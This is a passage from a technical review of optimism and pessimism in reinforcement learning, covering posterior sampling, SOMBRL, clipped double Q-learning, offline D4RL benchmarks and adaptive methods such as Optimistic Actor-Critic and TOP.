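Luis and colleagues compared PSRL with three optimistic agents on DeepSea, running each method for 1,000 episodes with five seeds at each grid size. The optimistic agents used the exact equation, the earlier bound, or the variance of values across sampled environments. Learning time was defined as the first episode by which an agent had found the reward in at least 10% of its episodes so far. All three optimistic agents learned faster than PSRL. The agent using the exact equation had the shortest learning times and the lowest regret, and its lead grew with grid size.

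This reverses the ranking that Osband and Van Roy found on a similar task, but the optimistic algorithms were different. Together, the two experiments suggest that the size of the bonus matters more than whether the agent uses optimism or sampling. The DeepSea comparison may somewhat favour the optimistic algorithms, because the experimenter can adjust their coefficient λ, while PSRL has no such coefficient. Luis and colleagues also allowed local terms as low as −0.05 on this task because they found that this improved the results, although the choice fits their theory, since no state recurs in DeepSea.

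The second test violates that assumption. The agent starts in the middle room of a row of seven connected rooms, each five cells by five. There is a small reward at the start, another small one in the leftmost room and a large one in the rightmost. A move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The exact equation again had the lowest regret, well below that of PSRL, over 5,000 episodes of 40 steps, averaged over ten seeds. This result is stronger evidence than the one from DeepSea, because other researchers had found that PSRL did better than optimistic methods on tasks of this kind.

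The agent that used the variance across sampled environments did much worse than the two that used equations. Luis and colleagues attribute this to its larger variance estimates, which took more episodes to shrink. If this explanation is right, the equations probably underestimated the uncertainty in this environment. Sampling environments and solving each one gives a valid estimate of the variance even when states recur, whereas the equations assume that states don't recur. Part of the equation-based agents' advantage may therefore come from using a smaller bonus rather than a more accurate one.

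### Average and worst-case guarantees

The theoretical dispute is about two kinds of regret bound. A Bayesian bound limits the average regret over environments drawn from the agent's prior, while a worst-case bound holds in every environment of a given class. An agent can have low average regret and still do badly in an environment that is unlikely under its prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) raises this limitation of PSRL. The limitation applies to deliberately difficult tests like DeepSea, which a spread-out prior would almost never produce.

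On the Bayesian side, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that PSRL's regret over K episodes grows as √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. No algorithm can have a better rate across all priors. Earlier proofs needed restrictions on the prior or gave a slower rate. The bound also has a second term of order S²AH², which matters in short experiments. With 175 states, 4 actions and 40 steps, roughly the size of the seven rooms, the main term exceeds the second only after about 860 million episodes, if constants and logarithms are ignored.

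The optimistic algorithm UCBVI reaches the same rate in the worst case by adding bonuses inside ordinary Bellman updates, without searching over a set of environments. This result weakens Osband and Van Roy's argument that optimism must either waste data or require too much computation, at least for environments with a small table of states.

Plain PSRL still has no worst-case bound, according to *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026). The variants that have one add optimism. For example, OPSRL widens the posterior, draws several candidates and plans with the most favourable. In the five-model example, taking the best of three draws would raise the chance of trying the new action from 20% to 49%. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) describes other ways to combine posterior sampling with optimism, such as tilting the posterior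 towards models that predict more reward or cutting off low sampled values.

Boone and colleagues propose a different change, because the best policy for a sampled environment may be a poor way to gather information. Their agent draws one environment per episode and checks whether its best policy is also optimal in the environment estimated from the data. If so, the agent exploits what it knows. Otherwise, it follows a separate exploration policy chosen in advance. They prove that regret then grows only as log K when the best policy is unique, but with a multiplier that depends on the exploration policy. In DeepSea, uniformly random exploration would reach the cells near the far corner only about once in 2ᴸ episodes, so the multiplier would grow exponentially with L.

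### SOMBRL: optimism with learned models

Neither approach is easy to apply to robots. When the model is complicated, it is often intractable to draw a complete environment from the posterior or to search all plausible models for the most favourable one. One optimistic method, H-UCRL, makes the search manageable by letting the planner choose where each next state falls within the model's range of uncertainty. This adds one control for every dimension of the state. For a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state dimensions, the planner would have to choose 88 numbers at every step.

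Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid the search. Their agent learns a mean model μₙ, which predicts the next state, and a measure σₙ of the model's uncertainty about that prediction. It then plans as if the mean model were correct, but adds the uncertainty to the reward. In episode n it picks the policy that maximises the expected value of

Jₙ(π) = Σ [r(x, a) + λₙ σₙ(x, a)]

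where the sum runs over the states x and actions a of a run simulated with the mean model plus noise. With λₙ = 0, this is greedy planning, which ignores uncertainty. With a very large λₙ, the agent explores and disregards the task.

Because σₙ measures uncertainty about the next state, the agent also earns a bonus for uncertainty about details that don't affect reward, such as how a loose cable will swing. QU-SAC's bonus depends on the value and should leave such details out. SOMBRL also adds up uncertainties step by step, so the objection about overshooting through time applies to it. Lowering λₙ cannot fully solve this, because the sum can rank policies in the wrong order. A hundred steps with independent uncertainties of 0.1 receive a total bonus of 10, twice that of a single step with an uncertainty of 5, although the standard deviation of their total is only 1.

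The theory nevertheless shows that a large enough λₙ makes the score optimistic. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen in advance, J(π) ≤ Jₙ(π) for every policy. The bound covers the best policy, so the score of the policy the agent picks is at least the best expected return available.

To prove this, Sukhija and colleagues replace the true environment with the mean model one step at a time. The damage from each replacement depends on the prediction error and on how much reward is at stake in the rest of the run. In a calibrated model, the error stays within βₙ times the stated uncertainty. Adding up the steps shows that the true return and the mean model's return differ by at most λₙ times the total uncertainty along the run, if

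λₙ = C T (1 + √d) βₙ / ω

Here T is the number of steps, d the number of state dimensions, ω the standard deviation of the noise, and C the larger of the maximum reward and the maximum uncertainty. The coefficient λₙ is far too large to use. For example, with C = 1, T = 200, d = 2, βₙ = 2 and ω = 0.1, λₙ is about 9,700, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would earn a bonus of 97 on a step whose reward is at most 1. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues treat λₙ as a setting to tune.

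The lemma leads to a worst-case regret bound over N episodes of order Γ^(3/2) √N, where Γ is the most information N episodes could reveal about the dynamics. The proof assumes continuous dynamics and policies, bounded rewards, Gaussian noise of known size and a Gaussian process model, which gives a mean and an uncertainty for every input. It also assumes that the true dynamics are smooth as defined by the model's kernel, a function that determines how closely the values at nearby points are related. For very smooth dynamics, Γ grows only logarithmically and the regret is sublinear. For the rougher Matérn family of kernels, the bound is sublinear only if the smoothness parameter exceeds the combined number of state and action dimensions. The common choice of 2.5 is too small even for Mountain Car, which has three state and action dimensions in total.

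Even in the smooth case, the bound is far too loose to predict the outcome of an experiment. For Mountain Car it grows as (log N)⁶ √N. An agent that loses 1 in every episode has regret N, and with all constants set to 1, the bound stays above that until about 10²⁰ episodes.

Related bounds for continuous control suggest that some of this looseness is avoidable. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* that the regret of posterior sampling grows only with the square root of the information gained, though their bound is Bayesian. *UBP2* (2026) extends the optimism lemma to agents that must learn both the reward and the dynamics, adding a term for errors in the value estimate at the end of the planned steps.

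The experiments support SOMBRL more directly than the bound does. With Gaussian process models on Pendulum and Mountain Car, SOMBRL outperformed H-UCRL, greedy planning with the mean model, and planning that averages over plausible models. H-UCRL came second and used about three times as much computing time as SOMBRL. Sukhija and colleagues think H-UCRL did worse because its optimisation problem is hard to solve well.

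They then built a version with an ensemble of neural networks, a SAC policy and an automatically tuned λₙ. They compared this optimistic agent with two greedy agents. One planned with λₙ = 0, and the other maximised the average return over the ensemble, which is the mean objective. On the sparse-reward versions of Mountain Car and CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole, the optimistic agent solved the task and both greedy agents failed. These results are medians over five seeds, so the optimistic agent succeeded in at least three of the five runs. It also did best on the other tasks in this comparison, including a simulated humanoid.

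The advantage was less consistent on tasks where the agent sees only images. Sukhija and colleagues added the same bonus to Dreamer, an established algorithm that learns a model from images. The optimistic version matched ordinary Dreamer on most tasks but beat it on Finger Spin, in which a robotic finger spins an object, and on the Atari game Venture, where rewards are sparse and ordinary Dreamer never scored. The gap widened when they added action costs to image-based tasks and when they made the reward sparser for a model racing car. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also report that their optimistic agent outperformed strong exploration methods.

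## The case for pessimism

A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, an effect called overestimation bias. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 too high on average.

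Taking the maximum can cause overestimation even when the errors in the value estimates are not independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that if m actions have equal true values, and the errors sum to zero with a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. With ten actions and C = 1, it is at least 1/3 too high. They also distinguish this bias from deliberate optimism, which favours actions that the agent knows little about. Overestimation bias is a by-product of taking a maximum, so it can favour any action, including one from which the agent has little left to learn.

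### How overestimates spread

A critic learns partly from its own estimate of the next state's value (bootstrapping), so overestimates spread to earlier states. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions, and each new estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Taking the highest estimate adds a bias of 0.154 at every step. If the estimates converge, the total bias B satisfies B = 0.154 + γB. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, B is 15.4, a hundred times the single-step bias.

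The bias differs between states and actions, so it can change which action ranks highest, whereas a uniform bias would leave the ranking unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied the effects in DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games with a neural-network critic. In six games, they compared the critic's estimates with the discounted scores the trained agent actually earned. The estimates were consistently too high. In two games where they became extremely large, the agent's scores fell as the overestimation began. Their alternative, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network but evaluates it with an older copy. Its estimates were much more accurate, and it scored higher in several games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

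### Clipped double Q-learning

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found the same bias in actor-critic algorithms for simulated robots. Double DQN's method offers little improvement there. The actor changes slowly, so the current network and its older copy make nearly the same errors. Two separately trained critics work better, but they learn from the same data and from each other's estimates, so some of their errors still coincide. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore train both critics on the smaller of the two estimates, a method they call clipped double Q-learning:

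target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Taking the smaller of two estimates introduces a downward bias. If the errors do not influence which action the policy picks, the smaller of two independent estimates with unit noise is about 0.56 too low on average. The bias is much smaller when the policy favors actions whose values are overestimated. If the policy picks whichever of the ten actions above has the highest estimate from the first critic, the smaller of the two estimates for that action is only about 0.05 too low on average, because the second critic's error for that action still averages zero and its estimate is usually the smaller one.

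Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimates far less harmful than overestimates because the policy avoids underestimated actions, which limits how far the errors spread. They add that the smaller of the two critics' estimates drops further where the critics' errors vary more, so the policy favours states whose values it can estimate reliably. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) shows that the smaller of two estimates equals their mean minus one standard deviation. Clipping, which uses this smaller estimate, is therefore a pessimistic objective with λ = −1 and an ensemble of two. Standard SAC includes clipping, so an experiment that compares an optimistic agent with SAC has a pessimistic baseline rather than the mean objective.

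### Learning from a fixed dataset

An online agent can at least test its overestimates. An offline agent, with only its fixed dataset, cannot.

Suppose a dataset records 10,000 tries of one action, which succeeds 60% of the time, and one try each of ten others, which each succeed 40% of the time. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the ten succeeded on its only try. Any that did will have an estimated success rate of 100%, so an agent that chooses by estimated success rate will always pick one of them over the better action.

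The lower-confidence-bound rule avoids this mistake. For each action a, the agent computes an interval that very probably contains the true value R(a), then picks the action with the highest lower end, R⁻(a). With a standard 95% bound that covers all eleven actions at once, the lower end is about 0.58 for the well-tested action and below zero for each of the others.

The rule's guarantee has a short proof, which Jiang and Xie (2025) give in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Let a* be the best action and â the one the agent picks. If the intervals are valid, then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â), and R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*) because the agent picked the highest lower end. It follows that

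R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The agent's loss is therefore at most the amount by which it underestimates the value of the best action, a*. Similarly, the proof for optimism bounds the loss by the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of the policy it chose. The optimistic bound shrinks because the agent collects data on its own choices, whereas the pessimistic bound is small only if the dataset already contains enough data on a good action. The same proof works with any other action in place of a*, so if the best action is poorly covered, the agent still does nearly as well as the best of the well-covered actions.

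Jiang and Xie extend this to tasks with many steps. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, their pessimistic policy π̂ satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C log(N/δ)/n)

for a chosen comparison policy π. Here V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded steps, and N is the number of candidate value functions times the number of candidate policies. The coefficient C measures how thinly the data cover the situations that π would encounter. For a single choice of action, it is one divided by that action's share of the data, so it is about 1 for the well-tested action above and about 10,000 for each of the others.

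Without pessimism, the bound uses the largest C of any candidate policy, because the agent might be misled about any of them. If every sequence of choices leads to a different state, 20 steps with two actions each give about a million possible paths. No dataset can cover them all well, so the largest C is at least a million. Pessimistic methods don't require data that covers every candidate policy, but they still require some coverage. Steier notes that when C is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

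The bound is more useful for showing what kind of data an agent needs than for predicting its scores. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, the factor in front of the square root is 10,000. Even with C = 1, guaranteeing a loss below 1 out of a possible 100 would take over 100 million recorded steps.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, a pessimistic algorithm achieves the best possible worst-case performance, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. For single choices between actions, however, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) cites a proof that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules all achieve the best worst-case rate, and that each can beat the others on particular problems.

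### QU-SAC on twelve offline datasets

Luis and colleagues tested pessimism on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They used three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) that earn a dense reward for moving forward. Each robot has four datasets, drawn from a random policy, a partly trained policy, the partly trained policy's training history, and a mixture of partly trained and expert behaviour. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

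For each dataset, they trained the models first and then a policy with λ = −1, using simulated runs of 15 steps. To test whether an uncertainty penalty is enough by itself or also needs clipping, they ran each method with one critic per model and with two clipped critics per model. The table gives average scores over the 12 datasets, with five random seeds for each.

| Method | Without clipping | With clipping |
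|---|---|---|
| Mean of the critics, no penalty | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Penalty from the critics' disagreement | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| QU-SAC, penalty from the variance network | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| MOPO, as reimplemented by Luis and colleagues | 52.1 | 66.8 |

Without any pessimism, the average score is 48.8. The QU-SAC penalty alone raises it to 70.4, and clipping alone, which takes the smaller of two critics' estimates, raises it to 70.7. Either form of pessimism therefore adds about 22 points on this benchmark, and estimating the value's variance has no advantage on average over clipping. Combining them doesn't improve QU-SAC further. Luis and colleagues think λ = −1 is too strong once clipping has already lowered the estimates, because the variance network produces large uncertainties.

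The benefit of pessimism depends on the environment, even when the algorithm, the value of λ and the types of dataset are the same. Without clipping, the QU-SAC penalty raises the average score by 49 points on Hopper, 14 on Walker2D and 1.5 on HalfCheetah.

Luis and colleagues also compared the clipped version of QU-SAC, which scored 70.2, with published scores for other model-based methods, all pessimistic. MOPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the largest spread that any model predicts, averaged 49.4. COMBO, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, averaged 66.8. RAMBO, which trains its model to make the policy look worse, averaged 68.7. CBOP, which weighs value estimates by their uncertainty, had the highest average, 79.3. The differences between QU-SAC, COMBO and RAMBO are too small to rank the ideas behind them. Reimplementing MOPO raised its average from 49.4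 to 66.8, which is more than the gap between any two of the other methods.

### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer model-based methods outperform COMBO and RAMBO, which QU-SAC roughly matched. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROMI, a pessimistic method that trains its model to predict next states about as bad as the worst state within a set distance of the one in the data. On D4RL and NeoRL, another collection of offline datasets, ROMI clearly outperforms RAMBO and matches or beats stronger methods such as MOBILE and Count-MORL, especially on datasets where RAMBO does poorly. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents another pessimistic method, which penalises uncertainty, and reports better results than MOPO, COMBO, RAMBO and MOBILE. That comparison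 leaves out CBOP, the best of the methods that Luis and colleagues compared, so it doesn't show whether the new method beats CBOP.

Qiao and colleagues also show that pessimism can go too far. RAMBO uses a weight of only 0.0003 for the term that makes the model adversarial. When Qiao and colleagues raised the weight to 0.05 or 0.1 on one of the HalfCheetah datasets, the value estimates became extremely negative, and at 0.1 training collapsed. In ROMI, the distance limits how bad the imagined states can be.

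Model-free methods are also competitive. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that its method averages 91.4 on nine D4RL robot datasets. If these exclude the three random-policy datasets, as is common, the comparable averages are 96.7 for CBOP and 85.0 for QU-SAC without clipping. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze, the same method averages 75.8, compared with 49.0 for CQL, an older pessimistic method. Pessimism can therefore work with sparse rewards when the dataset already shows how to reach them.

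*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) questions whether offline agents need pessimism. In its example, the dataset covers only one of two actions, and that action succeeds half the time. After training, the agent makes 100 choices and sees the result of each. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, it always takes the familiar action. The paper's alternative agent maximises its average return over all plausible environments and remembers what has happened so far, so it can briefly try the other action and keep whichever works better. If ten tries are enough to tell which is better, this agent gets about 3 fewer successes than the penalised one when the other action succeeds 20% of the time, and about 30 more when it succeeds 80% of the time.

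This example relaxes the assumption that makes pessimism attractive, because the agent can still learn after training. Ni and colleagues then applied the idea to robot tasks, where removing the penalty brought back overestimation. They controlled it with simulated runs of 64 to 512 steps. The critic estimates the value of everything after a run ends, and discounting gives that estimate less weight as runs get longer. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. The algorithm still guards against uncertainty by ending a run where the models disagree too much. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and achieved the best known result on seven. It did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage. Pessimism is therefore an effective way to control overestimation offline, but not the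 only one.

### Pessimistic underexploration

The main objection to pessimism is that an agent gathering its own data never corrects its underestimates, because it avoids the actions it undervalues. Fujimoto and colleagues count this avoidance as an advantage. Suppose two critics value an untried action at 0.1 and 0.9, and a familiar action is worth 0.4. An agent that uses the mean, 0.5, would choose the untried action, while one that uses the smaller estimate, 0.1, would choose the familiar one.

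Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration and describe how it can get worse during training. If the pessimistic critic has a false peak, the actor moves towards it and then narrows its range of actions around it. Suppose a better action lies three standard deviations from the policy's average action. Random noise reaches that far in the right direction about once in 740 steps. If the policy's standard deviation halves, the same action is six standard deviations away and noise reaches it about once in a billion steps, so the agent almost never collects the data that would remove the false peak.

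Ciosek and colleagues checked that this happens in practice by plotting SAC's critic and policy at six randomly chosen states during training on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot. One of the six plots shows a policy that has narrowed around a false peak. This confirms that the problem exists, but doesn't show how common it is or how much it reduces reward.

A defender of pessimism can reply that random action noise explores enough when rewards are dense. SAC's bonus for randomness keeps the policy from narrowing completely. An agent with a one in 740 chance of choosing the better action would try it about 1,350 times in a million steps, and with a dense reward a single try can reveal the improvement. If the reward came only after three such actions in a row, the chance would be about one in 400 million. Ciosek and colleagues accept that the bonus helps somewhat, but object that it does not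 direct extra exploration to the area around a false peak, where the agent needs it. Half of the noise also moves the agent back towards actions that recent policies have already tried.

Results on dense-reward tasks mostly support the reply. Ciosek and colleagues compared SAC with Optimistic Actor-Critic, which explores optimistically but keeps a pessimistic critic. The optimistic version did somewhat better on Ant and reached a high final score on Hopper. The two tied on Walker2D, and the HalfCheetah results varied too much to separate them. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, the hardest task, where the optimistic version scored 5,033 and SAC 4,586. Replacing the optimistic estimate with the pessimistic one, while still shifting exploration towards higher-valued actions, clearly hurt performance only on Humanoid.

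Even the Humanoid result is uncertain. *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reran both algorithms on newer versions of four of these tasks.

| Task | SAC | Optimistic Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,307 ± 418 | 5,867 ± 292 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,410 ± 2,219 | 5,211 ± 2,354 |
| Walker2D | 3,939 ± 262 | 4,113 ± 217 |
| Humanoid | 5,087 ± 170 | 4,850 ± 279 |

Each algorithm leads on two tasks, and SAC is now ahead on Humanoid. Underexploration may still slow SAC down, but these scores are weak evidence that it matters much when rewards are dense.

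Where underexploration matters, an agent can't solve it by training on the larger of its two critics' estimates, because that would worsen overestimation. With ten equally good actions, the agent would pick the highest of twenty noisy estimates instead of ten, and the average error would rise from 1.54 to 1.87.

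## The case for using both or adjusting the degree

The arguments for optimism are mostly about which data an agent should collect, while those for pessimism are mostly about what it should conclude from the data it has. An agent that learns while it acts has to decide both, so it might act on a high value estimate and learn from a low one. Algorithms such as SAC allow this because their critics can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Other methods use one estimate for both purposes and adjust its degree of optimism during training.

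### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Ciosek and colleagues propose Optimistic Actor-Critic as a remedy for pessimistic underexploration. It keeps SAC's two critics and computes three estimates from the mean Q̄ and standard deviation σ of their values, where σ is half the gap between the two values. In the table, the critics' values for an untried action are 0.1 and 0.9.

| Use of the estimate | Formula | Example |
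|---|---|---|
| Training the critics | Q̄ − σ | 0.1 |
| Training the actor | Q̄ − 3.65σ | −0.96 |
| Exploring | Q̄ + 4.66σ | 2.36 |

Ciosek and colleagues found the multiples 3.65 and 4.66 with an automated search on four simulated robots. The settings it selected train the actor more pessimistically than SAC does and explore with strong optimism. The search ran only one seed per setting, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

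SAC draws its actions from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. To explore, Optimistic Actor-Critic keeps the shape of this curve but moves its centre uphill on the optimistic estimate:

μ_E = μ + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here g is the slope of the optimistic estimate at μ, and δ limits how much the two policies can differ, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the action has a single component, the formula moves the centre by √(2δ) standard deviations. In the earlier underexploration example, moving the centre three standard deviations in the right direction means that random noise reaches the better action on about half of steps, instead of one in 740.

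Ciosek and colleagues limit the shift because a very different policy could destabilise learning or take a disastrous action that ends the episode. The slope is also reliable only near μ. Yet the search selected a shift of 6.86 standard deviations, at which the two bell curves hardly overlap. The version that makes four updates per step uses a shift of 3.69.

Disagreement between the critics affects only the direction of the shift, so the shift is just as long when they agree completely. This optimism therefore doesn't fade with experience as a confidence bonus does. Replacing the optimistic estimate with the pessimistic one clearly hurt only on Humanoid, perhaps because both estimates usually gave the same direction for the shift on the other robots.

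Ciosek and colleagues outperformed SAC on Humanoid without tuning on that task, but they used a slightly different update rate for their own method. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues later ran SAC and Optimistic Actor-Critic with ten seeds per task in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Optimistic Actor-Critic scored much higher on Ant (4,761 against 3,421) and Hopper (2,896 against 2,237), slightly lower on Walker2D, and almost the same on Humanoid (5,349 against 5,315). Across the published comparisons, it has no consistently large advantage on any robot.

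### Two actors

A shift based on a local slope can't represent a more complicated exploration policy. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2023) therefore trains a second actor network. In its Dual Actor-Critic, the optimistic actor collects all the data, while the pessimistic actor supplies the actions for the critics' targets and chooses the agent's actions after training. A penalty on the KL divergence between the two actors keeps them from becoming too different.

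Nauman and Cygan tested the division by removing one part of the algorithm at a time, on 15 tasks with ten seeds each. The scores below are relative to the complete method.

| Version | 2 updates per step | 16 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimistic actor for everything | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| No penalty on divergence | 0.42 | 0.77 |

This is strong evidence for separating the two roles. The same optimism that worked well for collecting data ruined the agent's performance when it was also used for learning. But the separation can go too far. Without the penalty, the optimistic actor can diverge from the pessimistic actor and collect little data about the actions the pessimistic actor would take, so the critics have to extrapolate the values of those actions.

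On a wider set of 30 locomotion and manipulation tasks, the complete method matched the best competitor's final score in 60% of the training steps. The competitors included SAC and Optimistic Actor-Critic. The second actor added about 15% to the running time.

### Tactical Optimism and Pessimism

Moskovitz and colleagues set out to explain why both optimistic and pessimistic algorithms had achieved leading results on the same kinds of task. They propose that the useful degree of optimism depends on the environment and on the stage of training. To test whether it depends on the environment, they trained two versions of one algorithm that differed only in the coefficient λ. The version with λ = 0 did better on HalfCheetah, and the version with λ = −1 did better on Hopper.

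Moskovitz and colleagues call λ = 0 optimistic because the average of the critics tends to be too high. In the terms used here, λ = 0 is the mean objective, so this experiment compares pessimism with neutrality and doesn't test a bonus for uncertainty. Their λ = −1 is also more pessimistic than clipping, because they define the standard deviation as √2 times the usual figure for two critics. If the critics' estimates are 0.1 and 0.9, λ = −1 gives −0.07 and clipping gives 0.1.

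Their algorithm, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), picks one of these two values of λ before each episode and uses it to train both the critics and the actor. It makes the choice with a bandit algorithm, which handles repeated choices where the agent sees the result only of the option it took. Each option has a weight w, and TOP picks it with a probability p proportional to eʷ. After episode m, it updates the weight of the option it used:

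w ← w + η (R_m − R_{m−1}) / p

R_m is the total reward in episode m and η is a step size. Dividing by p makes the weight changes larger for options that TOP rarely tries. Suppose η = 0.1 and both options start at p = 0.5. If an episode with λ = 0 earns 1 more than the episode before, that option's weight rises by 0.2 and its probability rises to 0.55.

The next table compares TOP with a version that has the same kind of critics but always uses ordinary clipping. The scores are averages over ten seeds.

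| Task | Always clipping | TOP |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,003 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Walker2D | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 5,642 | 6,336 |

TOP scores 9% to 18% higher, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adapting and how much from being less pessimistic on average. That requires a comparison with both fixed values of λ, which Moskovitz and colleagues report only for HalfCheetah and Hopper. On each of these, TOP matched the better fixed value but did not beat it. Adapting is still useful because the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which value suits the task.

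The evidence for adjusting λ according to the stage of training is weaker still. TOP came to choose λ = 0 more often on Humanoid and λ = −1 more often on Hopper. On Ant it became more pessimistic until about halfway through training, then less so. These trends show only which values the bandit chose. To show that changing λ during a run improves learning, TOP would have to beat every fixed value on the same task.

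The bandit's feedback also reflects only short-term returns. An episode that earns little but collects valuable data counts against the λ that produced it, and TOP credits the resulting improvement to whichever λ it uses next.

Zhang and Yao's earlier method, QUOTA (2019), learns which estimate to act on. It selects among groups of quantiles of the return distribution, so its optimism is about random variation in returns and doesn't fade with experience.

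### Adapting before any reward arrives

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Until the first success, R_m − R_{m−1} is always 0, so TOP's weights do not change and it keeps choosing λ at random.

How much this slows learning depends on what the options share. In DeepSea at L = 50, an agent that follows the simple optimist in a random half of its episodes, and a useless strategy in the rest, needs at most about 5,100 episodes on average, twice the limit for the optimist alone. If only one of ten options explores well, the limit is 25,500. Both are still far fewer episodes than random exploration needs. But TOP's options share their critics, so a pessimistic episode can lower the estimates that a more optimistic episode would then follow. Random choice also helps only if at least one of the options is good. In the five-model example with a familiar action worth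 0.3, neither λ = −1 nor λ = 0 leads the agent to try the new action.

The first success doesn't show which λ is better either. With η = 0.1, it raises the probability of choosing the successful λ from 0.5 to 0.55. If the next episode fails, that probability falls back to about 0.50 if TOP used the same λ again, or rises to 0.60 if it used the other one. If the task also penalises actions, the feedback is misleading even before the first success, because an episode scores better when the agent moves less. The bandit would then come to favour whichever λ makes the agent passive.

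Some methods avoid the problem by adjusting the degree without using reward. Dual Actor-Critic sets a target for the divergence between its two actors, raising the optimistic actor's λ when they behave too similarly and lowering it when they differ too much. Turning off this adjustment reduced the score to 0.84 of the full method's with 2 updates per step, but only to 0.99 with 16. The rule works from the first step of training, even in a sparse task. However, if the critics hardly disagree because the agent has never seen a reward, the rule will keep raising λ until small accidental differences between the critics drive exploration. The agent would then explore deliberately, but with no information about where the reward is.

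*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mismatch between value estimates to adjust two coefficients, one for the critics' targets and one for the actor. Each coefficient is multiplied by the average gap between pairs of critics. If the actor's estimates in a batch of data are mostly above the critics' targets, the agent raises the critics' coefficient and lowers the actor's. Otherwise it does the reverse, so in both cases the two sets of estimates move towards each other.

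With this rule, the critics' coefficient quickly became pessimistic, while the actor's stayed between neutral and optimistic. Training thus produced the same division that Ciosek and colleagues had built in by hand. The method also beat REDQ, a strong ensemble algorithm, on most of 14 control tasks. But its convergence proof applies only to a narrow range of coefficients. With ten critics and γ = 0.99, the critics' coefficient must stay within about 0.009 of zero, which is practically the mean objective.

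The mismatch is available at every step, but it measures whether the agent's estimates are consistent. If every critic predicts 0 everywhere in a sparse-reward task, the estimates are perfectly consistent even though the agent has learned nothing about the goal.

A third approach ties the degree of optimism or pessimism to the amount of data. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, compares two schedules. One fixes the percentile used as the pessimistic estimate, so the correction shrinks as data accumulate. The other fixes the size of the correction, so the agent guards against increasingly extreme outcomes. Both improved the trade-off between reward and safety. *SHAPO* favours the fixed-size correction because the number of steps can grow much faster than the agent's real knowledge, especially when the agent visits only part of the environment. For the same reason, an exploration bonus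 that shrinks as the total number of steps grows could disappear before the agent reaches its first reward.

Designers still commonly set the degree by hand. Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the actor and the critic separate coefficients and report that the method can beat leading algorithms if the coefficients suit the task. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), which bases its pessimism on aleatoric uncertainty, tests five levels and concludes that the right one depends on how the task's complexity interacts with the learning process. Both results support the premise of Moskovitz and colleagues. In a sparse-reward task, though, the designer has to choose the initial degree without evidence about which one will lead the agent to the reward.

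### Exploring optimistically with a cautious aim

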